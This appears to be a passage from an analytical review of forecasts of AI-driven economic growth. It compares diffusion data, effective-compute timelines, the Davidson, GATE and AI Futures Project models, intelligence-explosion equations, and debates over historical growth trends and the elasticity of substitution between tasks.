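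New companies could avoid much of the delay. The factory owners David studied were slow to rebuild partly because they already had buildings that worked, but a firm that starts with AI has nothing to rebuild. It still needs customers and often licences. In industries where those are easy to get, AI could spread much faster through competition from new firms than through the reorganisation of established ones.

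AI companies also don't have to wait for hospitals or banks before automating their own research. They already rent or own the computers, employ the researchers and can put a new model to work the day they finish it. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research produces superintelligence within a few years. He treats this kind of self-improvement as central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the dispute to whether AI can advance in the laboratory alone or needs feedback from use in the real world. A company can train a model on coding problems indefinitely in the laboratory, but the model may not learn to run a sales team that way.

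Narayanan answers that automated research, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate achievements, none of which implies the others. A company could automate its research without immediately putting anyone else out of work. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most with things that computers can check, such as speed and efficiency, and less with creativity. When Kapoor and his colleagues first tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. These results apply to models from mid-2026 or earlier, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

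The reply about research is a strong argument about capability, since the loop it describes could run entirely inside a few companies. It needs a further step as an argument about GDP, because the resulting AI has to produce something people buy. It might do so through new firms, robots or inventions good enough that customers and regulators accept them quickly. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that this would happen within a few years, but AI, unlike any earlier technology, could itself do the work of adapting to it.

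### Firms that use AI and work done with it

Official surveys show AI spreading quickly through firms, though most firms didn't use it in 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 7.7% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2021 and 20.0% in 2025. The OECD's figure for its members rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates that the EU figure grew 27% a year and the OECD figure 52%. For the United States, AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that Census Bureau data showed AI use below 10% in most sectors. The Census survey includes very small firms, which Eurostat leaves out, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Eurostat's.

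New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few firms are left to adopt them. If AI follows such a curve at the pace these surveys show, half of firms would use it by about 2030 on the EU figures or 2028 on the OECD's. In US factories, electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% of mechanical power to half. This comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading relative to motors, because a firm counts as an AI user even if one department uses a chatbot once a week, while the figure for motors measures the share of power they supplied.

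Business surveys give much higher figures. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI and 6% see results. The 90% figure probably reflects a focus on large companies and a loose definition of use. The gap between the two figures is more informative, and is what one would expect if most companies had bought AI but not yet reorganised around it.

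Surveys of individuals show the same difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it. Anthropic cites figures showing that 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison with personal computers, in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, but only 20% had used a PC within three. Narayanan and Kapoor had added that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that generative AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of US work hours.

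That range comes from a 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They later estimated that people used generative AI in 4.1% of work hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. Nearly all work still happened without AI almost three years after ChatGPT's release, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the share grew by about two-fifths in nine months, which favours their critics. It had also passed the 4.6% of the economy's tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect within ten years. However, he counted only tasks on which AI saves more than it costs, and people may use AI for an hour without saving much time.

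Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote in September 2026 that AI was in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion and was still a "rounding error" in most people's lives. The adoption figures are compatible with his description of the present, but they cover too few years to support a 50-year forecast. Figures from medicine would be more informative, because regulation and liability matter most there. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of US doctors used AI in 2024, for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes, but only 12% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

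## How the effective-altruist models reach explosive growth

The EA-origin frameworks start with the computing power that companies can buy and estimate what AI trained on it could do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor judge AI's progress by what people do with it. The frameworks that forecast growth then treat AI as a worker that factories can produce. The human workforce grows only as fast as the population, but an economy could add AI workers as quickly as it could build chips to run them. In many of these models, that is enough to produce growth of 30% a year.

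### Timelines from computing power

In "Biological Anchors", Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to a human brain, then projected when someone could afford it. She allowed for better algorithms, which need fewer operations to reach the same result. Forecasters call the combined effect of hardware and algorithms *effective compute*. If a new algorithm halves the operations needed, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

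Suppose such a system needs a million times the effective compute of the largest training run so far. If chips halve in price every 2.5 years, algorithms halve the necessary operations every year and companies double their spending every year, effective compute grows about 5.3-fold a year and reaches that level in just over eight years. If the estimate for the brain were too low and the true requirement were 1,000 times higher, the date would slip by only about four years. The delay would be longer if spending stopped growing, because the original millionfold increase would then take 14 years.

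The method is older than Cotra's report. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's median was 2050. The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good for its time, although Moravec's two dates are 30 years apart.

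Cotra's method assumes a level of spending on AI and estimates when transformative AI will arrive, without modeling the wider economy. Growth of 20–30% a year appears only in her definition of transformative AI, so the idea that AI could raise growth that much needed a separate argument.

### Davidson's two models

Davidson's 2021 report bases its argument for explosive growth on a feedback loop in economic history. For thousands of years, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people, so growth accelerated over the long run. The loop stopped around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. If AI could do people's work, extra output could pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas and restart the loop.

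According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), Davidson tentatively gave a 30% probability to explosive growth this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI existing. If her definition is taken literally, Cotra was much more confident, giving an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Open Philanthropy's researchers therefore disagreed about what AI would do to growth.

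Davidson's 2023 model, often called the Full Takeoff Model, returned to timelines and added a feedback loop that Cotra had left out. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and uses Cotra's approach to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to do all of them. Its most important new input is the gap between that amount and the smaller amount at which AI could do 20% of the tasks. As AI crosses the gap, it does more of the research, which makes software and chips improve faster, so it crosses the rest of the gap sooner. At the 5.3-fold yearly growth in the example above, effective compute would take about five and a half years to grow 10,000-fold without AI's help, and less with it.

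With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data, the same model gives a median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Three routes to 30% growth

Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review at Epoch AI with support from Open Philanthropy. They looked for every way AI that can broadly replace human labour might produce explosive growth, and then for reasons it might not. They measured the 30% threshold against the previous peak of world output, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count as explosive growth.

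#### Increasing returns

Their main argument uses the idea production function. Published estimates for the United States imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). Suppose an economy doubles its machines, AI workers and research effort. A second copy of every factory and worker should double output, and the better technology adds another 25%, so output rises to 2.5 times its original level. The economy can then afford to more than double its inputs next time, so growth accelerates.

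In general, if output rises in proportion to *K*^β, where *K* is everything that investment can increase, growth accelerates when

0.32 + β > 1, or β > 0.68.

Today β is only about a third, because investment can increase capital but not the number of people. The sum is about 0.65, so this loop doesn't yet produce explosive growth. AI that replaces workers could raise β towards one.

Jones and Tonetti use almost the same figure for research, a third rather than 0.32. Their forecasts are lower because machines in their model need decades to take over the remaining human tasks, not because the two economists are more pessimistic about research.

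#### A digital workforce

Explosive growth is also possible without technical progress, if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that computing hardware to match it would cost about $15,000. In a standard growth model with US figures for labour and capital, output then grows by more than 30% a year if the economy invests at least 20% of its output, as Western countries have often done.

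The calculation depends heavily on the cost per worker. *GATE* uses a more cautious figure for the same chip, Nvidia's H100, which costs $30,000 and does about 10^15 operations a second. At one chip per worker, the investment rate would have to be 32%. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu's cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. Falling hardware prices could solve that problem in a decade or two.

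The cost of robots might be harder to bring down. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000 but leave robots out of their calculation. Adding one such robot for every AI worker would raise the necessary investment rate from 20% to 83%. Their result is therefore much stronger for office work than for an economy that also needs machines to cook, build and repair things.

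The economist Robin Hanson had published a similar argument in 2001. In his model, output grows by 4.3% a year before machines replace people and by roughly 40% afterwards, about as fast as computing capacity was improving.

#### A fast one-time gain

Even a level effect can look explosive if it arrives quickly. Suppose machines can do all but a fraction *f* of tasks without limit, and workers move to the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of ε between tasks, output is multiplied by

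(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − ε))

The last column shows how quickly the gain would have to arrive for growth to average 30% a year:

| Tasks left to people | Elasticity between tasks | Output multiplied by | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 18 years |
| 10% | 0.33 | 32 | 13 years |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16 | 11 years |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8 | 8 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu think an elasticity as low as a third is implausible, because most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find higher values. Those studies are weak support, since the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, as Jones and Tonetti point out. But even at Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, automating 90% of tasks would multiply output 27-fold, so how long the gain takes to arrive matters more than its size.

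The formula also assumes unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of workers in the US.

### Objections and odds

The review considers nine objections. The table gives six, with the verdict on whether each would prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
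|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains from using AI are too large for a worldwide ban to last | Unlikely |
| Land and energy run short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold | Unlikely |
| Automation takes too long | The slowest plausible transition lasts 30–40 years | Unlikely |
| AI needs human supervision | People would have to keep about a quarter of tasks, with a low elasticity between tasks | Unlikely |
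| Research gets harder than expected | A digital workforce could grow fast without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt to such a large change | Unlikely |

They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the strict rules for nuclear power. They also cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a technology will spread between countries, but weaker evidence about whether a country will let AI replace its own doctors and lawyers.

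The reply on timing might not hold in the slowest case the review considers. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold, growth would average 30% a year only if the transition took less than 35 years, and the review's range for the slowest case includes 35 years. According to the review, a constant pace of automation would produce slow growth first and very fast growth at the end, because when tasks depend on one another, automating the last few removes the last bottlenecks.

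Erdil and Besiroglu consider each of these objections unlikely to succeed, but they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. The small risks add up, though Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent, because many depend on the same elasticity. They also stress that the forecast applies growth models to conditions far outside the data economists have tested them on.

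### Inside GATE

Erdil then led the work on GATE, a model that simulates AI investment, automation and output together. The *GATE* paper describes each step in enough detail to show what produces the fast growth.

#### From money to effective compute

Investment in AI pays for chips and for research on better chips and software. Better software makes every existing chip more productive, while a better chip design improves only chips bought later. About 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

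Several limits restrain the growth of compute. The faster the stock of chips expands, the more each added chip costs, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build and depends on specialised suppliers. Chips and software can also improve only up to a maximum efficiency. Because computers give off heat, usable compute can never exceed 2 × 10^38 operations a year, roughly what the most efficient possible chips of today's kind could perform using the energy from 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

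The economy divides its compute between training AI and running it. A model needs to be trained only once to be copied any number of times, but every copy needs compute to run. Using more compute to run a model can partly make up for using less to train it. In one example from the paper, running a model with 100 times as much compute gives it the abilities of a model trained with ten times as much.

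#### From effective compute to automated tasks

Two numbers determine how much work AI can do at a given level of effective compute. The first is the effective compute at which AI could do every task. The second, adapted from Davidson's 2023 model, is how far below that level AI begins to take over tasks beyond those it already does. Between that starting point and full automation, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

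Suppose AI already does 10% of tasks and full automation needs 10^36 operations of effective compute, a million times the level at which AI starts to take on more tasks. AI's share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches 10^30. Each tenfold increase then adds 15% of all tasks, so AI can do 25% at 10^31, 40% at 10^32 and everything at 10^36. Nobody has measured this relationship, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is the simplest assumption. If the last tasks needed much more compute than the line implies, the fastest growth would come later.

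#### From automated tasks to output

In GATE, AI and people together supply labour, which the economy combines with ordinary capital and, optionally, a fixed input such as land. Tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so GATE includes bottlenecks. It leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. A planner with perfect foresight decides how much to consume, invest in AI and invest in everything else.

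In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth may pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Reaching 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of tasks. The results surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back until automation was nearly complete.

The speed of automation accounts for much of GATE's early growth. Under the formula for a one-time gain, with an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited machine labour on 30% of tasks makes total labour about 2.5 times as productive. If the economy achieves this gain in five years and builds enough capital to match, output grows by 20% a year. Spread over 30 years, the same gain would add about 3% a year.

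Turning on three optional constraints on growth together lowers growth at 40% automation to 12% a year, but growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

GATE's dates are less believable than its link between automation and growth. In the default simulation, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. This happens because the model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, to automate work for which people earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less. Erdil doesn't personally expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Potlogea and Ho argue only for moderate confidence, and think anyone who puts the probability of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% is probably miscalibrated.

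### Borrowed equations and new ones

Most of the economics in these models is conventional:

| Part of the model | Origin | Use in the EA-origin frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Research produces ideas, which get harder to find | Charles Jones's 1995 growth model | Applied separately to AI software and chips |
| Output depends on many complementary tasks | Zeira, then Aghion and colleagues | AI takes over the tasks one by one |
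| Households trade consumption today for more later | The standard Ramsey model of saving | Determines investment in *GATE* |
| Compute determines which tasks AI can do | Moravec and Cotra, developed by Davidson | Replaces an assumed rate of automation |
| AI research speeds itself up | Early AI researchers, developed by Davidson | Lets AI progress accelerate ahead of the wider economy |

The assumption that most hastens explosive growth in these models is that more compute automates more tasks. Aghion and colleagues assume a pace of automation, and Jones and Tonetti estimate one from past data. In GATE, automation speeds up whenever companies buy more compute or improve their software, so today's rapid growth in AI investment leads directly to rapid automation. Academic economists have begun to use the same idea. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, growing compute automates increasingly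 complex tasks.

In GATE, a richer economy spends more on improving chips and software, but the input to research is money rather than researchers. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model therefore can't represent the popular idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly without more chips or a larger economy. The most recent models focus on that possibility.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

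The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model in December 2025. The model uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead of comparing AI with the brain. METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with a given probability, based on the time a skilled person would take. The forecast extends the trend in task length to the point at which AI could replace all of a company's programmers.

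The model then simulates the automation of the rest of AI research. Once AI can write all the code, progress depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. After that, progress accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration fades until more chips become available.

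In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put his median for full automation of coding at mid-2032. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and 60% that it would within three. The next two updates brought the dates forward:

- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo now thought AI would need to handle tasks of one year rather than three. At his estimate that task length doubles every four months, this change alone saves about six months.
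- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added AI revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers as alternative guides, because nobody knows what task length would be enough to replace a programmer. The forecasts became slightly earlier.

The November update changed them much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a probability below 4%. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

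| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in the speed-up for each gain in AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

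All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform the best human experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on recent evidence about Anthropic. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and METR said that a speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold wouldn't be surprising. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2 rather than 1.7, and progress would be much closer to what the model had predicted. The forecasters don't yet know why their model was wrong, which is a reason to trust its new dates less. Even so, the doubling in speed of a company's AI progress is direct evidence of the feedback loop that was only an assumption in earlier models.

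The model covers AI research and leaves out automation of the wider economy, so none of these dates is a forecast of GDP. The AI Futures Project's closest equivalent to an economic forecast extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025 and growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The project gives this extrapolation some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

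### When automated research becomes explosive

The 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek connects automated AI research to growth in the whole economy. It starts from the same equation in Jones's 1995 model that GATE uses.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies that equation to AI that does all the research while running on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. As in the earlier growth models, progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. For the economy as a whole, the returns are only about a third of that rate, so automating research alone would not be enough. AI software may be different, because it has improved very quickly relative to research effort.

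Davidson and colleagues extend the analysis to an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others. Better software speeds up chip design, and better chips run more software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could alone. Suppose that doubling research effort makes software 0.8 of a doubling better and chips 0.3 of a doubling better. Together they return 1.1 doublings of research effort for every one that goes in, which is enough for an explosion that neither field could sustain by itself. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, 0.32 + β > 1, similarly adds a contribution from technology (0.32) to one from investment (β).

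In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5% of work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. The academic literature has usually put much less weight on research. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production reliably raises growth substantially, whereas automating research may not transform the economy by itself.

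A model stops being realistic at the point where its result becomes infinite. Ord adds that this point is harder to reach than these equations suggest, because they leave out the time it takes to build each new generation of AI. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. But if training and testing always take at least a month, at most twelve fit, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. Progress could still be faster than exponential, so this weakens the case for a literal singularity more than the case for very rapid acceleration.

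Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions how the models use Jones's equation. The equation counts research effort as a single total, so enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. This simplification may be acceptable for a whole economy, but it describes AI research poorly, because many copies of a weak model may never produce the idea that a strong one would.

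Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, human researchers become the bottleneck. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. An explosion requires both the share and the efficiency to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles.

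Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks, measured by how much AI's progress raises the limit that human bottlenecks place on research. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A software explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

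## Which assumptions separate economists from explosive-growth modellers

Like Tadepalli's simulations, Acemoglu's formula depends heavily on disputed inputs. It gives about ten times as much productivity growth with Aghion and Bunel's inputs as with Acemoglu's own, though still less than one percentage point a year. Results from growth models with complementary tasks can change much more when the inputs change. Economists and explosive-growth modellers both use these models, so each side's numbers can be used in the other side's equations.

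### The pace of automation

Suppose that machines supply unlimited labour for every task firms automate, that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and that firms build enough equipment to keep up. The yearly growth of output then depends only on how quickly firms automate and on the elasticity between tasks:

| Pace of automation | Growth with elasticity 0.3 | Growth with elasticity 0.6 |
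|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Half of remaining tasks in ten years | 10% | 19% |
| Half of remaining tasks in five years | 22% | 41% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and a 1.7% pace of automation, which they estimated from US data. GATE uses an elasticity of about 0.6, and its default run automates work far more quickly. Replacing the lower elasticity with the higher one nearly doubles growth, while moving from the slowest pace to the fastest multiplies it about ninefold. The two sides' disagreement about bottlenecks therefore matters less than their disagreement about how quickly machines will take over work. The table leaves out shortages of computing power, which would lower growth, and faster research, which would raise it.

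Models of AI research have a similar weak point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research may weaken if people still have to do part of the research, or if data or computing power runs short. Two forecasters could accept the same equations and still disagree about whether the loop will stay strong enough for an explosion.

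### GATE with added frictions

Epoch AI's researchers tried the opposite exchange and gave their own model some of the obstacles that economists mention. They did so because they found its default forecast far too aggressive. Potlogea and Ho describe a run with three changes:

- The planner counts only a tenth of each dollar's effect on research, because real companies can't capture all the benefits of what they discover.
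- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

Even with all three, growth was 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive around full automation. In the default run, growth could pass 20% a year at only 30% automation.

Undervaluing research barely changed the planner's initial spending on AI. Adding the investors' doubts lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone actually spends.

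The assumption that displaced workers can't move to other tasks is stricter than most economists would make. With GATE's elasticity, unlimited AI labour on 40% of tasks would make total labour about 3.7 times as productive if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and 2.2 times if they didn't. But the assumption can't keep growth low when automation is fast, because even the smaller gain would produce growth of 17% a year if it arrived within five years and the supply of capital kept up.

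Simulating investors' doubts is a much weaker test. The *GATE* paper explains that AI always eventually automates everything in these simulations, and investors drop the pessimistic view once events contradict it. The run therefore measures the effect of wrongly doubting full automation and can't show what would happen if the doubters were right.

None of the three changes slows the adoption of AI that already works, and slow adoption is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern. The *GATE* paper also lists scarce training data, new tasks for human workers, and laws that reserve some jobs for people among its omissions. Other omissions could make its growth forecasts too low, the largest being AI's effect on research outside computing.

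Potlogea and Ho worry that if they keep adding bottlenecks, they may be forcing the model to give the answer they want. Anyone who adjusts a model until its growth rate looks believable is relying on a prior about growth, and so are economists who design models to reproduce steady 2% growth.

### Twelve thousand years of growth or the last 150

Whether 30% growth seems absurd depends on which period of history one treats as normal. Davidson contrasts a "standard story", which extends the steady 2% growth of income per person in the richest economies since about 1870, with an "explosive growth story", which extends the acceleration of total world output since 10,000 BCE.

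*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fitted an equation to the longer record, from annual world output of $1.6 billion, when four million people lived on $400 each, to about $74 trillion in 2019. Apart from random shocks, the equation makes the growth rate proportional to output raised to the power of 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold. Each 3.5-fold increase therefore takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. In the equation's projections from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years.

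Roodman thinks the equation will stop applying before output becomes infinite, and concludes that the world economy tends to be unstable. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

#### How well the long trend fits

The equation fits poorly in the two periods that matter most, the Industrial Revolution and the years since 1990. For each date, Roodman used only earlier data to simulate many possible paths for world output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than on about 95% of those paths, and it was unusually high again in 1870 and 1913, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier trend. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low compared with the simulations.

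The recent miss has a large effect on the forecast. The fitted equation puts growth in 2020 at about 7%, roughly twice the actual rate of recent decades. Without random shocks, the number of years until growth reaches 30% is

(1/0.55) × (1/*g* − 1/0.30), where *g* is the growth rate today.

That gives 20 years if growth today is 7%, 46 years if it is 3.5%, and 85 years if it is 2%. Davidson built a variant of the model tied to actual recent growth, which moved the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to 2082. The variant's 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, so the long record gives almost no guidance on timing.

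Davidson also tried leaving out the oldest data. The original model still put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% when the records began in 1300 or earlier, but not when they began in 1600.

The early figures are also unreliable. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. A commenter replied that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a theory with separate eras of growth needs more parameters to fit the same facts.

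Evidence from England gives some support for a transition. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) estimates that productivity grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. It attributes much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to land becoming less important in production, rather than to faster productivity growth. Even if there was only one transition, that wouldn't rule out another. *A note on historical economic growth*, written to defend the claim that this could be the most important century in history, calls the fit with acceleration reasonable but ambiguous.

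#### Population as the cause

Besides fitted growth curves, the case for acceleration draws on Kremer's comparison of five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE, including Eurasia, Australia and Tasmania. The larger a region's initial population, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. This held for all five regions, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain its technology without any effect of population on ideas.

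Mokyr and Voth (2009) point out in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870* that growth in Kremer's model never stabilises unless birth rates fall. Birth rates did fall in rich countries from about 1880, so Davidson concludes that the long trend is no reason to expect explosive growth unless AI can replace workers. This undermines Roodman's date more than Davidson's argument, because we can't tell from a trend in past output when such AI will arrive.

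#### Problems with the steady trend

Steady growth is also hard to explain. In many models, growth stays constant only if one parameter has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or fades. Davidson thinks the most likely explanation is that a growing population supplied enough researchers to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, so if he is right, growth in income per person should slow too. Davidson expects growth to decline if AI doesn't transform the economy.

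The last 150 years are still a serious problem for anyone who expects growth to start accelerating again by itself. US income per person rose about 14-fold between 1870 and 2016. If Roodman's equation applied to the United States alone, the country's growth rate should have roughly quadrupled over that period, but it barely changed. The comparison is loose because his equation describes the whole world, where countries share ideas, but world growth can't keep accelerating for long if growth in the leading economies doesn't.

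The historical data shown to experts can also influence their forecasts. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900–2000 but nothing about the longer-run acceleration of growth or about advanced AI.

Davidson argues that someone who trusts neither story should still consider another large increase in growth possible, because growth has risen before for reasons nobody fully understands. He puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, based on a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does. His best guess of about 30% is also an overall probability, although Erdil and Besiroglu present it as conditional on advanced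 AI.

### Benjamin Jones's review of Davidson

Benjamin Jones, who developed the 2017 model of automation with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and thought growth of 30% very unlikely. He first challenged the claim that such growth had a precedent. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so it could do so again. Benjamin Jones replied that the multiple depends entirely on the starting figure. If early growth was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, but nobody would conclude that growth of 300% is therefore possible. History shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

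Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. The exchange didn't settle how unlikely explosive growth should seem before one looks at the evidence about AI.

They came closer to agreement on how long such growth might last. At 30% a year, income would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas US income has risen to only about 100 times subsistence over all of human history. Davidson answered that ten years at 30% would produce roughly a century of normal growth, which is extreme but less so. Benjamin Jones then said that a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible. They had disagreed partly because Davidson's threshold didn't specify how long growth had to stay above 30%.

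Their clearest numerical disagreement was over the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, Benjamin Jones calculated that income would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. If nobody changes jobs, the same formula gives the lower figure with an elasticity of about 0.37 and the higher one with about 0.67. If displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, both results would double, to three times and eight times today's income. Even a threefold increase over about four years would mean growth of 30% a year.

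Benjamin Jones also questioned the structure of the models, which usually assume that once machines can do a task, more machines will produce more of it. But a million extra self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel would need a new invention, and AI might have to wait years for experiments to test its ideas. He also saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work. Advances in AI have since made this last point out of date, but the car example applies however capable AI becomes.

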